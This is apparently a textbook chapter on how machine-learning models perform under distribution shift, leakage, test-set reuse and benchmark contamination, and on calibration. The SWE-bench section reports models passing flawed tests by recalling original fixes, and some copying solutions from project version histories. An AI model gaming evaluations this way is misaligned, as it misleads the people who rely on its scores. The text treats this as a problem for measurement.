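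That is only slightly reassuring for the apple growers, since nobody will remove the difficult pictures before they use the classifier. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) tested ImageNet models on pictures from LAION, a huge collection of web images with captions. Most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points. Accuracy was another 5 to 10 points lower when each class was weighted by how common it is in LAION.

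### Accuracy on the line

In Recht and colleagues' experiment, a model's accuracy on the old images predicts its accuracy on the new ones almost exactly. For ImageNet, the relation is close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For CIFAR-10, the slope is 1.69, so a model that is one percentage point more accurate on the old images is typically 1.69 points more accurate on the new ones. Recht and colleagues take this to mean that more accurate models are more robust. But comparing percentage points can be misleading, because a model with 98% accuracy has much less room to improve than one with 60%.

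The probit transform corrects for this. It replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share a of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The last column of the table applies the transform to some of Recht and colleagues' results:

| Test set and model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop after transform |
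|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model is no more robust than the older method, although it lost less than a quarter as many points.

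Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The transformed accuracy is the expression inside the outer brackets, which is linear in s. All classifiers therefore lie on a straight line when we plot their transformed accuracy on one test set against that on another. If the two sets differ only in their mean difficulty, every classifier loses the same amount of transformed accuracy. With σ = 1, a loss of 0.45 means the new images are 0.64 harder on average.

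In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data after the probit transform. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the ImageNet copy, and 98.4% on satellite images, where the models were trained on pictures taken up to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from P moved it along the line but not off it.

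Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this pattern, because it allows a wide range of error rates on Q unless P and Q are nearly the same. Here, accuracy on the new data is clearly lower but still easy to predict. If the nursery's classifiers followed such a line, the staff could use their own test photographs to choose the best one for growers. They would still need labelled photographs from growers to find out where the line lies.

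The line also makes it possible to measure robustness separately from general accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on familiar data. On ImageNet, the line predicts 68.6% on the new images for a model that scores 80% on the old ones. If such a model scores 73% on the new images, its effective robustness is 4.4 points. A model that scores 85% on the old images and 74.2% on the new ones is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is about zero.

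Pretraining on other data sometimes produces effective robustness. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on other tasks. The networks became more accurate on both familiar and new data, but they stayed on the usual line for satellite images and a copy of CIFAR-10. They followed a different line for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The researchers suggest that the variety of viewpoints in ImageNet could help with unfamiliar camera positions but is of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from above. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the copy than the usual line predicts. Another study that Miller and colleagues cite found that pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness during fine-tuning.

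### Where the line breaks

For some shifts in the data, there is no clear linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour tissue. The test images come from another hospital, which stains and photographs its samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The variation remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

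The relation was also weak when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. A calculation for linear classifiers suggests why. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. A classifier with weights w that has no constant term then has the transformed accuracy

(w · μ) / √(wᵀΣw)

Adding noise with covariance N changes Σ to Σ + N. If N = 3Σ, the denominator doubles for every classifier, so all the scores halve and remain on a line. But noise that is equally strong in every direction harms classifiers more if they rely on directions in which the images vary little. Miller and colleagues tested this with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and the line then accounted for 93% of the variation, compared with 44% for ordinary noise.

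The relation can also reverse. In the earlier example with the grey bench, a classifier that relies on the background has 95% accuracy on P, and one that relies on the spots has 90%. If the background is unrelated to disease in the growers' pictures, the first classifier's accuracy on those pictures falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%. Choosing the model with the higher accuracy on P would then give growers the worse one.

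Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal. Part of the mechanism follows from the earlier benign overfitting calculation, in which fitting noisy labels with 100,000 weak features added only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error on P. If those features vary five times as much in the new data, the added error is 25 times as large. A model that gains accuracy on P while fitting the noise more closely can therefore lose accuracy on Q. Sanyal and colleagues add that shortcuts can contribute when they overshadow more complicated features that are reliable.

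Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test set on which all models follow a rising line cannot be used to identify which of them rely on harmful shortcuts. If a shortcut fails badly enough in the new data, the models that use it should fall below the others. A neat line may therefore mean that the test does not include the most harmful kind of shift.

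### Losses in hospitals, forests and shops

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example of a model that did worse in use than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, using records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis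 cases.

Part of the gap may have come from how Epic measured success. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating their judgement. Epic had also compared the predictions with non-clinical outcome labels. Results also varied greatly between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

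Epic released a second version in 2022. The main change, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is that each hospital trains the new model on its own data, whereas the first version had fixed coefficients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. Epic's own figures for the second version, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time Epic had not overstated the average performance.

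The comparison may be biased, because the second version sent alerts to doctors while the first ran silently. An alert may lead a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. However, the share of patients who met the definition stayed about the same after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

Although the model discriminated well, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis when thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases. The threshold needed for this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases than it expected. The health system with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a larger share of false alarms than one with an AUC of 0.85, because sepsis was less common among its patients (1.8% compared with 6.4%). Wong and colleagues recommend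 that each institution validate the model locally. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Wildlife research provides an example of a larger drop in accuracy. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, cite a 2020 study of a network trained on over three million camera-trap photographs from 18 projects across the United States. The network was right on about 97% of photographs from those projects, but on as few as about 36% in other collections from the same region. Its varied training data did not prevent the drop when backgrounds, distances and species appeared in a new combination. They also cite work on bird flocks in which the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked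 them by hand.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most current measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside narrow settings. Their article is an opinion piece without new experiments, and the 36% is the lowest of several results, so it shows how large a loss can be rather than its usual size. The evidence from Miller and colleagues is also more favourable, since the model that did best on familiar data was often close to the best on new data. But O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that users cannot predict the size of the loss from a benchmark score. They recommend that researchers publish their test images and offer online tools for testing a model on one's own labelled pictures.

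A moderate drop in performance can hide a larger change in how the inputs relate to the labels. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again. The retailer trained its model on customers from before a large "buy one, get two free" promotion and tested it on later ones. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676, a drop of only 7% but almost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Customers who received large discounts by email had been less likely to buy again before the promotion, but were more likely to do so after it. A model that had learned the old relation therefore adjusted its predictions for these customers in the wrong direction.

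### Training on several environments

If the training data come from several places or periods, the differences between them may show which patterns are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method. Suppose the nursery has two sites. The background agrees with the label in 98% of pictures from one site and 88% from the other, while the spots agree with it in 90% at both. In the log-odds calculation, the best weight for the background is ln(98/2) = 3.89 at the first site and ln(88/12) = 1.99 at the second, while the best weight for the spots is 2.20 at both.

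Ordinary training on equal numbers of pictures from the two sites sees 93% agreement and gives the background a weight of 2.59, so the model follows the background. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features h and a final layer w that minimise the total loss

R̂(w∘h, S₁) + R̂(w∘h, S₂)

on condition that w is the best final layer for those features at each site separately. No single weight for the background meets this condition, so h has to leave it out. If the background agreed with the label equally often at both sites, the method would have no reason to prefer the spots.

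Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training got 17% of the test images right, and invariant risk minimisation got 67%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found in a similar test that the choice of environments matters a great deal. Adding an environment in which the colour agreed with the label slightly less often did not prevent failures on the reversed images. Adding one in which the relation was mostly reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

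Success on coloured digits did not carry over to a broader comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that learn from several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also worked on invariant risk minimisation, compared nine algorithms (14 in a later version) on seven image collections. They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results.

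The results depend heavily on how researchers choose a method's settings. The new environment is no longer unseen if they use images from it to make that choice. If they use held-out images from the training environments instead, they may choose settings that favour the shortcut they want to avoid, as the nursery's validation set would. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider an algorithm incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

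WILDS, a collection of ten data sets from real applications, includes the satellite, wildlife and tissue images that Miller and colleagues used. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that do well on artificial shifts still have large losses on WILDS. It also attributes many of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing, so DomainBed's result has held up for those benchmarks.

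The meaning of the result is more controversial. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, ordinary training does well on many benchmarks because they don't contain shifts that make shortcuts fail. On the worst group of Waterbirds, ordinary training does much worse than simple rebalancing. But Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the specialised methods that do best on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. If the nursery suspects that the background will mislead its model in the orchards, that would mean a benchmark where the background also misleads models.

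Large-scale pretraining on diverse images, as with CLIP, has changed the comparison more than any of these algorithms has. But it also makes it harder to tell which data is new to a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not dealing with pretrained weights. If the nursery starts from a network already trained on millions of outdoor pictures, the model may do well on orchard photographs only because orchards were not new to it.

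### Language models on altered problems

This difficulty is greater for language models, because their training text may contain the test problems. One way round it is to alter known problems. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and wrote two new versions of each, one that the original method still solved and one that looked almost the same but needed a different method. On the versions that needed a different method, OpenAI's o1-mini was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was 12.9 points less accurate. Some of the drop may be because the new problems were harder, as with the copy of ImageNet, but Huang and colleagues also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still worked.

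Both models date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones have done far better on new problems. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results show high accuracy on problems that were not in the training data, but they don't measure a drop in accuracy, because nobody tested the models on familiar problems of the same difficulty.

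## Testing on held-out data

A model may do worse in use than in testing because conditions have changed or because the test was too easy, as it may have been for Epic's first sepsis model. A held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of risk only if it had no influence on the model, and such influence can begin before training. Suppose the nursery staff measure 500 colours and textures in every photograph, then search all 4,000 labelled photographs for the 20 measurements that best indicate disease. The test photographs have then influenced which measurements the model uses. To prevent this, the staff should set the test photographs aside first and base every later decision on the rest.

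### Cross-validation

Photographs in the test set can't be used for training, which is a real drawback when labels are scarce. K-fold cross-validation reduces this drawback by using each example for both training and testing, though never in the same run. The staff randomly divide their n examples into K equal folds, often ten. With ten folds, they train a model on nine, record its loss on each example in the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every fold. They average the n losses to estimate the risk, then usually train a final model on all n examples.

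With 4,000 photographs, the cross-validation estimate comes from ten models that each learned from 3,600, and none of them is the model growers will use. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) examine whether such an estimate measures the error of the final model or the average error of all the models that the same method would produce from other training sets of that size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that it is closer to the average. For any given set of inputs, the estimate is statistically independent of the final model's own error. Two teams with the same inputs but different random noise in their labels could therefore swap cross-validation results, and each would know just as much about its own model. The distinction hardly matters when there are many examples for each feature, because the possible models then have nearly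 the same error.

A more serious flaw in the usual confidence interval is that it treats the n losses as independent, although any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The variance of the estimate was about 2.65 times the value given by the standard formula. If every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the true variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the estimated one, so with n = 90 a correlation of only 1.9% is enough to produce this ratio. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation within the training folds, compares each result with the error on the fold left out, and uses the typical discrepancy to set the width of the interval. This brought the miss rate close to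 10% in many of their examples, but it takes many more training runs.

### Splitting by what will be new

A random split can greatly overstate a model's accuracy on new data when the data contain near-duplicates. Suppose the nursery's 4,000 photographs show 2,000 leaves, with two almost identical shots of each. A memorising model finds the most similar training photograph and repeats its label. For a leaf absent from the training set, this is no better than tossing a coin.

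The staff put 800 random photographs in the test set and the other 3,200 in the training set. For 80% of the test photographs, the second shot of the same leaf is in the training set, and the model is right. For the other 20%, it is right half the time. Its measured accuracy is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

but a grower's leaf is always new to it, so its accuracy in use is 50%. With ten shots of each leaf, the measured accuracy would be almost 100%.

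If the staff keep all photographs of each leaf on the same side of the split, the test gives the correct 50%. They also have to count leaves instead of photographs when they calculate the margin of error. If the 800 test photographs show only 80 leaves, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.7 points instead of 4.3.

How to split the data depends on what will be new when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study of tissue images that had the same patients in its training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients. Such a study should split by patient, and also by hospital if the model will be used in new hospitals. A program that judges essays by unfamiliar writers needs a split by author. A forecasting model needs a test set that is later than all its training data, because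 a random split would let it learn from Tuesday and Thursday before predicting Wednesday. But if a clinic will use a model only on its existing patients, their earlier visits belong in the training set, and a split by patient would underestimate the model's performance.

### Leakage

Leakage is a relation between inputs and labels that exists only because of how somebody collected, sampled or prepared the data. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers, from 17 fields, that describe errors in research based on machine learning. Every paper reported leakage, which affected 294 studies altogether. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

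The counts are probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The counts also don't measure the share of all such research that has leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan used the reviews they could find, not a representative sample.

Leakage can come from poor separation of training and test data, as with the colour measurements and the duplicate leaves. It can also come from a feature that the model shouldn't have, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The test set can also leave out difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

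Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research that predicts civil war from data such as a country's GDP and poverty rate. They found 12 papers with a train-test split and complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex methods such as random forests clearly outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and the other eight did not. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. If this procedure also uses the outcome column, a filled-in value for a test country can reveal whether war broke out there. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

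All four papers appeared in leading journals, so peer review is weak protection. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it. Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to answer 21 questions about how they separated their data, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test set fits the claim. But nobody can verify the answers unless the code and data are public.

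### Using the same test set many times

A clean test set loses its value if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose the nursery has 50 classifiers, each with a true error rate of 4%, and their mistakes are independent. On 800 test photographs, one classifier's measured error varies by about 0.7 points by chance. The lowest measured error among the 50 will typically be about 2.5%. Staff who report that figure would understate that classifier's true error by about 1.5 points.

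The damage can be much greater when the results also influence which models the developers build next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded one standard deviation in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

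We can reproduce the 63% with a short calculation. By luck, 32% of useless attributes have a correlation with the label more than one standard deviation from zero in the training set, and 32% do in the held-out set. About 10% do in both, and half of those have the same sign in both, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. On the held-out set, each of these leans towards the correct label by an average of about 1.5/√10,000 = 0.015. The sum of all 500 leans by about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. Its mean is therefore 7.6/22.4 = 0.34 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable with that mean is positive 63% of the time. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result.

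For k models fixed in advance and n test examples, the union bound limits the error in the test-set accuracy estimates to about √(ln k / n), ignoring constants. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that this error can reach √(k/n) if developers use earlier test results to build later models. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these figures are 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

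Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, Thresholdout, which reveals as little as possible about the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the program calculates the answer on both the training and held-out sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the analyst gets the training answer and learns only that the held-out answer is close to it. Otherwise the analyst gets the held-out answer plus noise, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the false accuracy of 63%. In a second experiment, with 20 weakly informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

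The guarantee requires far more data than this experiment used. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would take about 17 million held-out examples. They chose less cautious settings for the experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the ordinary held-out set remained the standard in practice.

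Ordinary test sets have also remained more reliable under reuse than the theory suggests. A large study of competitions on the website Kaggle by Roelofs and colleagues in 2019 found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test sets. The ranking of models also hardly changed on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which likewise suggests little overfitting.

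One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If the scores of the nursery's 50 classifiers had a correlation of 0.75, the expected understatement would fall by half, because one model can beat another by luck only on examples where their results differ. Having many classes also helps, because a wrong guess reveals the right answer when there are two classes but rules out only one possibility when there are 1,000. But the evidence comes mainly from large public test sets, and a company that tunes a model for months on a few hundred examples has less protection. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* found that repeating five-fold cross-validation five times was much safer for tuning than using a single validation set.

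### When the test is in the training data

A language model's training text may have included the test problems. Developers call this contamination. One example of a benchmark it can affect is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 public Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see.

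*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not include. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for a model. But the flawed tasks make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

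A model can pass a flawed test if it has memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the tasks: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much.

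OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model had seen, so nobody can correct the scores for this. A higher score might mean better programming or better recall of tasks the model had seen, and a failure might mean only that the test was wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way.

The replacement lasted only a few months. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. A model that failed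 all the broken tasks could score only about 70%, so the best models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, and some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions passed.

OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, but others have reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed". *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, checked all of SWE-bench Pro and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. This is another kind of leakage, which can happen even if the answer was never in the training data.

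### Private, dated and new test sets

One response is to keep the problems private. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this expensive but increasingly necessary. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for flaws of the kind that the SWE-bench audits found. Even a private test set becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly adjust their models based on their scores.

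A dated test set contains only problems that appeared after the model's training data ended. It is easy to check, and easy to produce where new problems appear regularly, as in competitions. However, every new model needs a later set, and scores may change between sets because the problems have become harder or easier. A problem with a recent date can also be a close copy of an old one.

Writing new problems for each evaluation avoids much of this, but such sets are usually small. With 100 problems, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 12 points, which is too wide to separate models that differ by only a few points. Developers may also have trained a model on material very similar to the new problems. Zou and colleagues call the result a benchmark shadow, a gain on the targeted test without a matching gain in wider ability. Their experiments give only indirect evidence of it, but the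 possibility is a good reason to test a model on several different kinds of task.

### What an average score can hide

These precautions all improve the estimate of an average, but an average can hide a serious weakness. The simplest remedy is to report results for subgroups. Suppose the nursery's 32 mistakes on 800 test photographs are distributed as follows, with intervals calculated using the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions.

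| Group | Photographs | Mistakes | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaves | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 2.8–5.6% |
| Mature leaves | 760 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.7–4.0% |
| Young leaves | 40 | 12 | 30.0% | 18–45% |
| Young leaves of one variety | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2–47% |

The classifier is clearly much worse on young leaves, which the 4% does not show. But the interval for young leaves is already wide, and the one for a single variety is nearly useless. To measure an error rate of 30% to within 5 points, the nursery needs about 320 young leaves. A random sample would need about 6,500 photographs to include that many, so collecting young leaves deliberately takes less work.

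A large test set can be limited in the same way if its rarest class has few cases. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a model of civil war whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. Its reported AUC was 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than simpler ones. Searching many subgroups for a weakness creates the opposite problem to choosing the best of many models, because the worst of 20 groups will look worse than it is. If the staff find a weakness this way, they should confirm it on new photographs.

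Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a particular shortcut can change one feature and keep everything else the same. For example, if they photograph each of 100 leaves on both a white board and a grey bench, a classifier that follows the background will change its answer for every leaf, however well it scored on the ordinary test set. The background must be responsible, because nothing else differs between the two pictures. The test doesn't require labels, since the right answer is the same for both.

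Synthetic data give more control, because the experimenters decide which feature is reliable. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe an example in which a feature x₁ causes y, and y causes another feature x₂. The variance of x₁ and of the noise in y is E², which differs between environments, while the noise in x₂ always has variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting y from x₁ is 1 in every environment. For x₂ it is 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E is 1 and 0.95 when E is 3. A model that relies on x₂ will therefore have the wrong coefficient when E changes. Yu and colleagues also note that most collections of real images vary only one thing, such as the background or the style, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that a model can handle other changes.

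A behavioural checklist applies the same idea to many abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method for language software in 2020. For the nursery's chatbot, it might include simple questions any adviser should get right, pairs of questions that differ only in a spelling mistake and should get the same advice, and pairs in which an added symptom should make the advice more urgent. Suppose 1% of growers give quantities in gallons, and the chatbot gets the dose wrong in 40% of these cases. This adds only 0.4 percentage points to its average error rate, but a checklist with 100 such questions would reveal about 40 wrong doses. Checklist scores do not estimate the error rate in use, because the people who write the checklist choose how often each kind of question appears.

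Subgroup tests, single-feature tests and checklists can find only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. External validation, in which another team tests the finished model on data from elsewhere, can also reveal unexpected ones. For example, the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model exposed its weakness without any theory of what was wrong. But a low score at a new hospital doesn't show which difference between the hospitals caused it, and a good score may not carry over to the next hospital. The independent examples for a claim about hospitals in general are hospitals, not patients, so a study of 200,000 patients in four health systems has a sample size of four.

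## Deciding whether to trust a single prediction

A doctor can't tell from a model's good average performance across many hospitals whether it is right about her patient. The apple grower with one photograph has the same difficulty, because the classifier's average error rate of 13% combines rates of 5% in daylight and 45% at dusk. Both need a signal with each prediction that stays reliable when conditions change.

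### What a confidence of 80% should mean

Most classifiers compute a number z, called a logit, for each possible label, and turn the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The highest of these probabilities is the model's confidence in its answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) calls a model perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are correct equals that confidence. If such a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 should be correct.

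The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If the leaf classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 96%, it is calibrated on the nursery's own pictures, where it is right 96% of the time. On the growers' pictures, where it is right 87% of the time, its ECE is 9 points. A version that gives 95% in daylight and 55% at dusk would have an ECE of zero there, and so would a version that gives 87% to every photograph, although the constant version doesn't help anyone decide about a single leaf. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.088 for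 the version that responds to the light and 0.113 for the constant one.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which is one reason *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats it as a secondary measure. If a bin holds only ten answers with a confidence of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically show a gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident, partly because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities on the test data became worse. Large networks can therefore overfit in their probabilities even when their classifications generalise well.

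Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence by dividing all logits by one number T, chosen on held-out data. With logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%, and with T = 2 it falls to 88%. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the answers and the accuracy do not change.

### Confidence in current language models

Developers can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or ask the model to state a number. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training on human preferences may make the token probabilities less well calibrated, and stated numbers can be more reliable.

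Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The average confidence was 88% and the average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, a model was given a person's sex and an age already reached. It had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For a guess within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than the true probability did. The average correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for the five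 reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

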